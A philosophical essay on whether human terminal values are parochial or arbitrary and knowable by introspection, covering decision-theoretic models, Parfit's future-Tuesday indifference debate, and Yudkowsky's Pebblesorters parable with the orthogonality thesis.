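# Are Human Terminal Values Parochial or Arbitrary, and Can We Know Them by Introspection?

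## Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants only for what they expect it to lead to. Most people want money chiefly for what it buys, but they want some of those things, such as an evening with friends, for no further purpose. Philosophers and economists also call terminal values final, intrinsic or fundamental preferences, and instrumental values derived or extrinsic ones. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, and writers usually introduce it with a chain of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), for example, starts with why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that helping satisfies their needs, which is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we go on to ask what is good about pleasure, and keep asking,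 at some point we can only answer that the thing just is good, which means it is good for its own sake.

Evolution, culture and upbringing gave people their terminal values, and a different history might have given them others, so these values may be parochial (peculiar to one species or culture) or arbitrary (lacking a justification they ought to have). A second doubt is whether people can know what their terminal values are. People ordinarily find out what they want by introspection (examining their own minds), which may be a poor guide to which of their wants are terminal and a worse one to what they would want after a radical change in their lives. Assessing either doubt requires a sharper distinction between terminal and instrumental values than the chain of questions provides, and decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, has one.

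### Penicillin and the black hole

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky built the distinction up from a very small model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A person's sister has a deadly pneumonia. The person wants to save her life and also wants to give her penicillin, and English has one verb for both. To pull them apart, Yudkowsky described an idealised decision-maker with four components:

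- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, or withhold it;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1, and without it the figures are 0.3 and 0.7.

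The agent scores each action by its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent gives the drug. Penicillin is not in the utility function, and the agent gives it only because it raises the probability of the outcome with utility 1.

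If the agent comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two pairs of probabilities swap. Giving the drug now has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so the agent's choice reverses. Its utility function stays the same, with survival at 1 and death at 0. An agent with the original beliefs who wanted the sister dead would also withhold the drug, but for a different reason.

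| | EU of giving | EU of withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs, wants her alive | 0.9 | 0.3 | give |
| Reversed beliefs, wants her alive | 0.3 | 0.9 | withhold |
| Original beliefs, wants her dead | 0.1 | 0.7 | withhold |

Someone who sees only that an agent withheld penicillin from a sister cannot tell whether the agent wanted her dead or had a false belief about the drug. Yudkowsky thinks that people in politics constantly mistake such differences in belief for differences in values. Two people who disagree about a gun ban may both want less crime and differ only on whether the ban would reduce it, yet each takes the other for a sociopath. Observing further choices would help distinguish the two cases. If both agents were convinced that penicillin works, the one who wants the sister alive would give it to her, while the other would still withhold it.

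The model also distinguishes the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions, although both are measured on the same scale. Yudkowsky uses this distinction against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish, so that a mother who helps her son wants only the happiness of believing that he is well. If that were her utility function, she would hardly sacrifice her life to push him out of the path of a truck. The defender of selfishness replies that she did it because the decision felt important to her. But this reply confuses the outcome she wanted with how strongly she favoured the act, and people favour every act they choose. The outcome she wanted was for her son to live.

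Instrumental values have no place in a model this small, because its actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the agent has to plan through intermediate steps. If getting into the car nearly always leads to the supermarket, and the supermarket to chocolate, it saves effort to treat getting into the car as a goal. This shortcut works only while those regularities hold. Someone who wants to drive a car would not get into it by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, because the car might then no longer get them to the supermarket.

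Other values can outweigh a terminal value, so a terminal value need not be something one wants whatever the consequences. In Yudkowsky's next example, saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He writes that he would cry for a while and not give the penicillin. Her survival is still a terminal value for him, both by common sense and in the model. Each outcome in the model is a whole future, such as "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" or "she dies and the Earth survives." If, to use invented numbers, her recovery is worth 1, the Earth's survival is worth 1,000, and the two add up, then giving the drug is worth 1 and withholding it is worth 1,000. Without the black hole, giving the drug is worth 1,001 and withholding it is still worth 1,000. Her recovery contributes the same 1 in both cases, and it is terminal because that 1 does not come from anything further.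 He withholds the drug in the black hole case only because the Earth's survival is worth more.

A commenter on the essay objected that life has no last move. A chess program searches some way ahead, stops, and scores the positions it has reached, which are terminal only in the sense that the search stopped there. Perhaps a person's terminal values are likewise just the points where the person stopped calculating. Another commenter replied that in chess only wins, losses and draws are terminal in Yudkowsky's sense, and that a terminal value is a fact about what an agent prefers. The reply is right as a matter of definition. A program that counts pieces does so because extra pieces tend to bring wins, and it will give up its queen for a forced mate. But the objection does describe how a person could mistake a stopping point for an end, and some philosophers doubt that minds contain anything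 except stopping points. That doubt is better discussed with the case of the miser.

### Where decision theory draws the line

The statistician Leonard Savage had published a fuller theory of the same general kind in 1954. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, illustrate it with a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Savage distinguishes acts (applying or not), states of the world (the university is disposed to accept her or it is not) and consequences (what results from each combination of act and state). Suppose she puts the chance that the university is disposed to accept her at 0.4, and assigns a utility of 20 to applying and being accepted, −10 to applying and being rejected, and 0 to not applying. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is greater than 0, so she applies.

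Savage's framework uses two functions. One assigns utilities to consequences and represents the student's terminal preferences. The other assigns expected utilities to acts and is calculated from those utilities and the probabilities. If her estimate of her chance of acceptance drops below one in three, she will no longer want to apply, but what she wants for its own sake will not have changed. However, the framework does not allow her to have preferences over states of the world as such, although a person might well want the university to be disposed to accept her even if she never applies. It also requires the utility of a consequence to stay the same whatever act produced it, which is awkward for anyone who cares how a result came about.

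In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that dropped the three categories. In his theory, people have preferences among propositions, and a single desirability function measures how welcome the news would be that a given proposition is true. The desirability of "I apply" is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the student applies. With her numbers it is 2 again. But the 20 for "I apply and get in" is itself an average, over getting in with or without a scholarship and with good or bad teachers. The function doesn't mark where the averaging ends, so it doesn't mark any preference as terminal, and Jeffrey's theory needs a separate account of which preferences are.

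Strohmaier and Messerli discuss an account by the philosopher Richard Bradley that is based on single possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might be. A world leaves no further consequence open, so its desirability is not an average of other desirabilities, and the desirabilities of all other propositions follow from those of the worlds. Yudkowsky's whole futures play the same role. This is mathematically clean, but a finite mind cannot hold a ranking of all possible worlds.

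Strohmaier and Messerli therefore use a person's psychology to distinguish terminal from instrumental preferences. They call a preference terminal (their word is "fundamental") if no other preference of that person, together with her beliefs, determines or justifies it. They admit that a preference that counted as terminal may shift when the options are described in finer detail, but they accept this as one more way in which people come to want different things.

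Their account suits the question of self-knowledge better than Bradley's because it concerns states that a person actually has and might hope to detect. It also shows how hard these states could be to detect. Suppose two believers both want to obey God and to do good. One wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it. The other wants to do good because he wants to obey God and thinks God commands doing good. As long as their beliefs hold, they may never act differently, even though what is terminal for her is instrumental for him. A want can also be both terminal and instrumental, as when a citizen prefers democracy for its own sake and because she believes it curbs corruption.

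The same distinction applies to changes in preference. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a buyer choosing between two lottery tickets, one in each of the seller's hands. She does not care which she gets until she learns that the winning number is 12345, the number she saw on the left-hand ticket. Her probability that this ticket wins jumps from 0.001 per cent to 99.999 per cent, and she now clearly prefers it. This is derived preference change, because she always wanted a winning ticket and has only learnt which one it is. Terminal preference change is a change in what an agent wants for its own sake. If the buyer stopped preferring wealth to poverty, her preference for the left-hand ticket would also disappear, although she had learnt nothing new about the ticket.

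A change in desire can result from learning something without being derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who learns by letter that a loved one has died and loses all desire for company. The news changes him much as an illness might, because nothing in it, combined with his other wants, gives him a reason to like parties less.

Some economists have tried to explain behavior without any change in terminal values. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people share the same stable tastes and that only their information and circumstances vary. People who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s later gave them up, though the jackets looked the same as before. On Stigler and Becker's approach, the wearers wanted social distinction throughout, and the jackets stopped providing it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that this defense of stable tastes requires assumptions that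 may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. They add that heroin use, which Stigler and Becker also tried to explain, interferes with the nervous system, where a person's preferences reside. The heroin objection is hard to answer, but the fashion example still matters because a wearer who sincerely reports that her taste has changed may have wanted the same thing all along.

### Contingent, parochial, arbitrary

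Calling a value terminal does not imply that it is good. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from the thing's being valuable in itself. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) illustrates the difference with a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no value. Terminal values are therefore open to criticism, and critics often conflate three charges.

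A value is contingent if the agent would have lacked it with a different evolutionary history, culture or upbringing. It is parochial if only one species, culture or period has it and reasoning agents in general do not share it. It is arbitrary if we should expect it to have a justification and it has none.

The charge that a value is contingent means little unless the critic says how different its holders' history could have been. If evolution may vary without limit, the holders of any parochial value, meaning one that some possible reasoner lacks, might have lacked it too, so every parochial value is contingent. In everyday cases, the person stays human and only culture and upbringing vary. A value can then be parochial without being contingent, if humans would hold it however they were raised but some other possible reasoner would not.

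A woman might want to understand how things work, for no further purpose, because of a teacher she happened to have at eleven. Her value is contingent, since she would not have cared with a different teacher. But it is hardly parochial. People of many cultures and periods have had it, and nothing about it is peculiar to humans. It is also not arbitrary, because she can say what she finds good about understanding without naming some further thing it is good for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually hold that even the value a thing has in its own right depends on its other features, as an experience may be valuable because it is pleasant.

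A father who wants to hear his baby laugh has a parochial value, because an intelligent species that abandons its eggs would not care about the sound. He would very probably have wanted the same thing in another country or century, and nobody expects him to justify it.

A driver in a long traffic jam who cares more about his own time than about that of the people in the other cars, simply because it is his, has an arbitrary preference. It takes no special upbringing, and most agents with purposes of their own would probably lean the same way. But the people he cuts in front of may fairly ask why his time should count for more, and he has no answer, as he would if he were taking a patient to hospital. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky gives the starker example of a stone tablet that commands murder and offers no justification. What is wrong with the command doesn't depend on who carved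 it or how many people obey it.

Evidence that human values are contingent is easy to find, but showing that they are arbitrary takes a further argument, which critics often omit. Most people believe that 7 + 5 = 12 because they were taught it at school, and with a different childhood they might not have believed it, yet the belief is justified. Values may differ from arithmetic in this respect. If there are no reasons for or against wanting something for its own sake, we cannot expect any terminal value to have a justification, and the charge of arbitrariness fails against all of them. Whether there are such reasons depends on whether rationality constrains ends, the issue behind Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

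### Wants that feel alike

To judge whether a person's terminal values are parochial or arbitrary, we first have to know which of her values are terminal. We can read them off the utility function in the penicillin model, but not off a human mind. Yudkowsky observes that the belief that one should ban guns and the belief that one should save lives do not feel different in kind, in the way that sight feels different from sound. Wants in the middle of a chain of reasons are even harder to classify. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think of reducing crime as an end in itself, and need a moment to notice that she wants it for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Her opponent may be unable to say whether he wants freedom for its own sake or for what free people can do with it.

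Memory is of limited help because people probably do not store the whole history of how they came to want what they want. They must instead infer whether a want depends on a belief. The penicillin example suggests they can do this by imagining that the belief is false and asking whether they would still want the same thing. Would she still want guns banned if a ban saved nobody? Would the believer who wants to do good in order to obey God still want to do good if God commanded cruelty?

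The test can mislead even when a person answers correctly. The bereaved man's taste for company was terminal, yet a piece of news ended it, so a want that vanishes with a belief may not have been instrumental. The citizen would still prefer democracy if she discovered that democracies are corrupt, although she would have lost part of her reason for preferring it. People also usually can't run the test for real, so they have to imagine the changed situation and predict what they would want in it, and they may predict wrongly.

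## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

A person may know exactly what he wants for its own sake and still seem to be mistaken in wanting it. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man to test whether such mistakes are possible. The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pains or pleasures that will fall on a future Tuesday, though when a Tuesday arrives, he cares about that day's pains and pleasures in the normal way. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

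Parfit ruled out the explanations that might make sense of this. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels the pain. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, and he has no other belief that might justify ignoring pain on that day. More information would therefore not change his mind. His indifference serves no other goal he has, so it is part of what he wants for its own sake.

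### Hume and the axioms

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume thought that a desire or emotion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. Hume accepted that a person could then prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He said the same of preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good, in a line from the same passage quoted in *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025). This nearly describes Parfit's man, who has no false beliefs and gets what he wants by booking the Tuesday operation.

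Decision theorists usually take a similar line. According to Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, they tend to find preferences suspect only when the preferences, taken together, break some logical or structural rule. For expected utility the usual rules are four axioms that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. To check the man against them, suppose that on Sunday he has these utilities:

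| Outcome | Parfit's man | Most people |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 0 | 0 |
| Mild pain on Monday | −1 | −1 |
| Agony on Monday | −100 | −100 |
| Agony on Tuesday | 0 | −100 |

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so he always has an answer.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Monday, and mild pain on Monday to agony on Monday. He also prefers agony on Tuesday to agony on Monday, because 0 is greater than −100.
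- Continuity: if an agent ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A 99 per cent chance of agony on Tuesday and a 1 per cent chance of agony on Monday scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = −1, the same as certain mild pain on Monday.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which the agent prefers. If a coin that lands heads will bring him agony on Monday whatever he chose, then choosing agony on Tuesday scores −50 and choosing mild pain on Monday scores −50.5, so he still chooses Tuesday.

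Most people's preferences also satisfy the axioms, and so would those of someone who wanted agony every day. The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together but not what the agent can want.

### Why the day gives no reason

Parfit replies to Hume that people reason about what to do as well as about what is true. Someone who acts for a reason can usually point to a feature of what he wants. He might read a book because it is witty, or because it explains the causes of the First World War. So a desire is open to rational criticism if its object has no feature worth wanting, even when the person has no false beliefs.

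Parfit lets people care about a wide range of features. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and some cannot bear the squeak of chalk but do not mind very similar squeaks. He thinks none of them is making a mistake. He also borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because he likes the idea, and calls this desire an excellent whim.

Preferences between pains are easier to criticise. A person might still choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to toughen himself for later ones. But Parfit's man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, and his only explanation is that the agony will be on a Tuesday. "This is no reason," Parfit writes, and preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

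Parfit describes two more imaginary people with the same fault. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other gives generously to victims of a flood within a mile of his home but will not help those a mile and a quarter away. Both exaggerate common attitudes, since many people care more about pains that are close in time and about people in their own community. Parfit objects that these two draw a line where nothing relevant changes, though he does not think it irrational to favour one's community. In 1984 he allowed that the ordinary bias towards the near might be defensible. But in *Interview with Derek Parfit* (Parfit 1995), he claimed that the distance of an ordeal is no reason at all to postpone it when postponing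 will make it worse.

Podgorski states the argument in a way that shows where it can be challenged. A rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another, and the day of the week on which a pain falls is such a difference. The argument does not also make it irrational to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because liking the taste of chocolate more is a reason to prefer it.

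A follower of Hume will reject the first step, because on that view there are no reasons for or against wanting something for its own sake. A less radical critic may accept that some such reasons exist but still think it permissible to want things without one. Or the critic may say that the man's indifference itself gives him a reason. Many people think it is good for a person to get what he wants. If so, it is in one way good for this man to have his pain on a Tuesday, and that is a reason for his preference. This last reply is odd, because he cannot have formed the preference for a reason that the preference created. Podgorski suggests that he might have begun with an arbitrary preference and later come to hold it for the new reason.

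Parfit's argument also threatens attitudes that most people would want to keep. If pain matters because of how it feels, the day it falls on is irrelevant, since pain feels no better on a Tuesday. But it also feels no better when it happens to a stranger, as Chappell points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, so the same reasoning counts against caring more about one's own pain. Parfit welcomed that consequence and used it against the theory that rationality requires self-interest. He was less comfortable with another of his own cases, which Phillips retells. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten-hour operation, though its only advantage is that it is over, and many philosophers think this hope is obviously rational.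 Anyone who condemns indifference to pain on future Tuesdays because timing can never matter has to condemn the patient's hope as well. It is safer to say that some differences in timing may matter but that falling on a Tuesday does not, although this relies on a judgment about which differences give reasons.

### Two ways to imagine the man

The philosopher Sharon Street, best known for an evolutionary argument against objective values, defended the man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Richard Yetter Chappell replied the same year in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. By Chappell's account, Street argues that the man can seem plainly irrational only as long as we leave the details vague, so we have to decide what he is like on a Tuesday.

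Suppose first that his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having put the operation there. This fits Parfit's wording best. His Monday and Tuesday preferences then conflict, and somebody else can profit from it. Say that on Monday he is due to have an operation on Wednesday that will cause him mild pain, which he would pay up to $50 to avoid. For $40, his clinic offers to move the operation to Tuesday, when it will be agonising. On Monday he doesn't care about agony on Tuesday, so he pays. At midnight he starts to care, and would now pay up to $5,000 to avoid the agony. The clinic offers to restore the Wednesday appointment for $1,000, and he pays again. On Wednesday he has the operation as first planned, but he is $1,040 poorer.

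A man who foresaw all this would refuse the first offer. Or he might pay the clinic on Monday to make the Tuesday booking irreversible. He would then lose only the fee, but on Tuesday he would go through agony he would give almost anything to escape. Chappell remarks that it is almost as if a different agent took over his body each Tuesday. If so, the Monday self's fault may be closer to cruelty than to bad reasoning.

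The fact that he can be exploited does not show that what he wants on any given day is irrational. Economists call an agent rational if it acts on preferences that are complete, transitive and reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself). *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that an agent whose preferences shift over time can meet this definition. Similarly, if two flatmates prefer different temperatures and keep resetting the thermostat, a landlord who charges for each change can profit from them even if neither wants anything foolish.

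Real people's preferences can shift in this way too. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) describes a woman called Victoria who minds five hours of past pain only as much as one hour of future pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours spent clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. By the end of her shift on Sunday, those hours are in the past and she minds them only as much as one future hour, so she wonders whether she has done enough. Dougherty thinks this change of mind is irrational. If he is right, many people share the fault, since most of us care less about pain once it is over. The fault is that she weighs the same hours differently once they are past, and it would be there whichever day of the week she worked.

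We can instead imagine that the man's attitude to Tuesday pain never changes. This man, whom Chappell calls Indy, is as indifferent to the pain while he is having it as he was the week before. Perhaps some strange evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from pain, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. The clinic can sell Indy the move to Tuesday for $40, and he gets what he wanted. It can't charge him again, because on Tuesday he has no wish to move the operation back and on Wednesday he has no regrets. Street thinks that once we picture Indy in detail, we will find him very unlike us but not obviously irrational, since he does not suffer on Tuesdays the way we would.

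### Pain that feels the same on every day

Chappell objects that Indy's indifference isn't about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no clock or calendar, he might notice one day that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. Since his pain feels different on Tuesdays, we cannot tell whether he cares about the day or the feeling.

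So Chappell proposes a third man, whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday by name. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, pain is as dreadful for him as on any other day. To distinguish him from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between intense suffering next Tuesday and moderate suffering next Wednesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, a machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. Someone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

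This refutes the idea that Indy's calm makes indifference to Tuesdays sane, but whether it restores Parfit's verdict is less clear. Chappell's man knows what he prefers and his preferences don't change at midnight, so the clinic could exploit him only by lying about the date. His preferences satisfy the four axioms. The evidence that he is irrational is that nearly everyone who considers his choice finds it crazy, and Chappell claims only that the man's indifference still seems intuitively irrational. Someone who shares Hume's view can agree that the choice is bizarre and horrifying but deny that the man has reasoned badly.

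In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell considers whether a requirement to treat like cases alike would show that the man's indifference is irrational. If pain is worth avoiding on other days and feels the same on Tuesdays, then it is worth avoiding on Tuesdays too. A follower of Hume could accept this requirement, because it concerns how desires fit together. But the man could satisfy it by ceasing to mind agony on any day, which would hardly make him more reasonable. He could also deny that the cases are alike, because one falls on a Tuesday. To answer him, we have to say that the day is irrelevant, which he disputes. Podgorski makes a related point about fruit. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples has inconsistent preferences. But it is consistent to prefer apples to oranges for no reason, and to object to that preference is to ask for a justification.

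### Whether tomorrow's agony gives a reason today

Parfit later argued more directly from agony. He claimed that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and that subjectivists, who think all reasons come from desires, cannot explain this. On their view, a person who does not now care about his agony next week has no reason now to prevent it. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, lists Street among the subjectivists who hold that only present desires give reasons.

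David Sobel, another subjectivist, replied to Parfit in 2011 with the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The man whose preferences change at midnight will have good reason on Tuesday to want the agony to stop, so on Monday he has a reason not to choose it. Sobel can thus criticise his choice without claiming that agony is bad whatever anyone wants, but he cannot criticise Indy's choice, because Indy will not mind the agony when it comes.

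Shemmer doubts that subjectivists are entitled to this principle. He imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live to accumulate wealth. He does not think such a life is wrong, but it does not attract him now, and he finds it hard to believe that he must start working towards it today. Sobel defends the principle by arguing that following it serves one's concerns, but the dispute is about whether future concerns should count now. Chappell adds that the principle at best gives the man a reason to act, while Parfit claimed that he has a reason to *want* to avoid the agony. The principle would also give the same support to an equally strong future desire for agony.

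### Ends that come with being an agent

Korsgaard offers a way to criticise ends without relying on a person's particular desires or on facts about value independent of anyone's will. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she starts, as Kant does, from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs a conception of himself, such as being a parent or a citizen, that he values and that makes certain things worth doing. He might give up any one of these roles, but he needs some such conception because he is a reflective creature who has to act for reasons, and he cannot stop being one while he goes on choosing. Korsgaard argues that if he takes anything to be a reason, he must therefore also value himself as a being who acts for reasons. She then argues, more controversially, that he must value the same capacity in other people.

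On this view every agent is committed to at least one end, however odd his other desires. It applies most directly to the man who changes at midnight. In a 1989 reply to Parfit, Korsgaard had argued that to carry out almost any plan, a person must treat his later self as the same agent. A man who deliberately makes his Tuesday booking irreversible is instead treating his later self as an obstacle. The argument is much weaker against Indy or Chappell's man, because each can value himself as a reasoner all week and agrees on Tuesday with the plan he made on Monday. To fault them, Korsgaard would have to show that valuing oneself as a reasoner includes caring about one's pain equally on every day, and it is hard to see how that follows from the ability to act for reasons alone.

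David Enoch pressed a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if nobody counts as an agent without having certain ends, someone could still ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without those ends. Trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of playing chess, but this gives a person a reason to try only if he has a reason to play. Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can opt out of agency as one can leave a chess game, and that even asking Enoch's question is an exercise of agency. Enoch replies that being unable to stop playing a game would not by itself give anyone a reason to win. The defenders' answer may show that the sceptic cannot avoid having these ends, but it does not obviously show that he would be mistaken to regard them as a burden.

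### Arbitrary values and reasons for ends

People who agree on every fact about Parfit's man can still disagree about whether his indifference is arbitrary, because they may disagree about whether wanting something for its own sake requires a reason. If it does, his indifference is arbitrary because he has no reason for it; otherwise, he just has a very unusual taste. Podgorski thinks the argument can run in either direction. Parfit was so sure the man is irrational that he rejected the theories that don't count him as irrational. Nobody has met such a person, though, and someone with more confidence in those theories may conclude that our reaction to him is unreliable.

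On either view, a value can be rare or serve no further purpose without being arbitrary. Even Parfit found nothing irrational in a wish for parsley on the moon, and a father's wish to hear his baby laugh is not arbitrary either. A critic who calls human values arbitrary has to find a case where people treat two things differently although the difference between them gives no reason to, and must also hold that it ought to give one. The bias towards the near is a much better candidate than the love of babies. People commonly put off a dentist's appointment only because the pain will come later, even though they know the delay will make the treatment more painful. In Parfit's later view, they are making the same mistake as the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

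## A species that values only heaps of pebbles

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a species that shares none of our values, unlike Parfit's man, who shares almost all of them and departs from them on one day in seven. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the Pebblesorters want to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, and they want nothing else for its own sake. Their philosophers agree that sorting pebbles is the only good reason to eat, mate or earn a living. Nobody knows how they came to care so much, but one suggestion is runaway sexual selection, in which a chance preference in choosing mates reinforces itself over the generations.

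The Pebblesorters cannot say what makes a heap correct, though an attentive reader will notice that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles (a number divisible only by itself and 1). They rely on intuition, which works for small heaps but not large ones. Three thousand years ago, a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 pebbles and proclaimed it correct. His successors took centuries to see that he was wrong (91 is 7 × 13). Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19, the prime factors of 1,957.

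In this history, Biko made an error, the philosopher gave a good argument, and later generations knew more about heaps than earlier ones did. The Pebblesorters called Heap Relativists are therefore wrong to infer from it that opinions about heaps only drift with fashion and that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. People can reason well or badly about a value, and come to understand it better, even if it looks pointless to everyone else. But this progress does not lead them towards other values. Becoming cleverer makes a Pebblesorter better at recognising large primes but no more likely to care about friendship.

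Yudkowsky meant the parable as a warning about artificial intelligence. The Pebblesorters are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that heaps of 8 are wrong, whatever goals its builders gave it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the parable's general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent could therefore become far more intelligent than humans without coming to want what they want.

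The thesis is about which minds are possible, so someone who believes in objective values can accept it if they also accept that an intelligent agent may fail to discover those values, or may discover them and not care. It fits less well with Korsgaard's claim that every agent must value itself as a being who acts for reasons. Korsgaard would have to say that the Pebblesorters are committed to at least one end besides pebbles, whether or not they have noticed.

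### Should and p-should

A few days after the parable, Yudkowsky used the Pebblesorters to argue that human morality is not arbitrary. Suppose one of them finds a heap of 38 pebbles and scatters it into two heaps of 19. She would say this was obviously the right thing to do, and we would say it was pointless. Yudkowsky thinks that she and we are answering two different questions rather than disagreeing about one. He marks the difference by putting "p-" in front of the Pebblesorters' words. What one p-should do depends on which heaps are prime, whereas what one should do depends on people's happiness and freedom, discovery, the lives of sentient beings, and much else that he does not claim to be able to list.

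Once we separate the words, the two species can agree on everything:

- 38 is not prime, and 19 is;
- dividing the heap is what one p-should do;
- dividing the heap is not something one should do.

Yudkowsky treats "arbitrary" in the same way. Sorting pebbles is arbitrary because it lacks the justification we would expect. The Pebblesorters have a different concept, "p-arbitrary", for whatever lacks a justification in terms of heaps. Music, jokes and kindness are p-arbitrary, but that is no criticism of them. When two species call different things "better", it is a mistake to infer that neither can be right. He points out that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, however much suffering it takes, yet nobody thinks we disagree with natural selection about what is good. He therefore insists that humans really are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about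 sentient lives, and adds that Pebblesorters are p-better than humans.

Several readers replied that every step of this argument still holds if the two species change places. A Pebblesorter philosopher could say that sorting is not p-arbitrary, that listening to music is only what one "h-should" do, and that she sides with her own species because it is p-right. These readers concluded that Yudkowsky is a relativist who has reserved words like "should" and "right" for human values. One of them compared him to someone who denies that time is relative. If five years pass on Earth while one passes on a fast spaceship, we can define "time" as Earth time and say that the crew are talking about "s-time", but the clocks will still show different elapsed times.

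The readers are right about the symmetry, but whether it makes Yudkowsky a relativist depends on the definition of relativism. Many relativists hold that an act is right if the speaker or her society approves of it, and his view does not imply this. He uses "right" to refer to a fixed set of concerns, so cruelty would still be wrong if a drug made everyone enjoy it, just as 9 would not become prime if the Pebblesorters came to like it. But relativists may also hold that no standard outside both species ranks one above the other, which his view does imply.

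Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) had already described this way of fixing the meaning of a word. Street argues that if "good" refers in each community to whatever that community's actual attitudes pick out, two communities with different attitudes are talking past each other, and neither can properly accuse the other of a mistake. She therefore refuses to count such views as realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

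The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a realist, answers that two communities can talk past each other while both state truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, such as that a heap of 19 is prime or that an act relieves somebody's pain. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, grants this but argues that it does not solve the practical problem of what to do. Suppose that humans and Pebblesorters arrive at an empty planet, which can become a garden or a quarry but not both. Even if they agree on every fact about what one should do and what one p-should do, they still have to decide which it becomes. A single person who knows both sets of facts can also ask which to act on. Telling her that she should do what she should does not help, because she also p-should do what she p-should.

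Few humans would take that question seriously, since nothing they want gives them a reason to sort pebbles. That explains why they can carry on as before, but it would not persuade a Pebblesorter. Yudkowsky's argument shows that we cannot infer that a value is arbitrary merely because another mind would lack it. He also concedes that human values are parochial.

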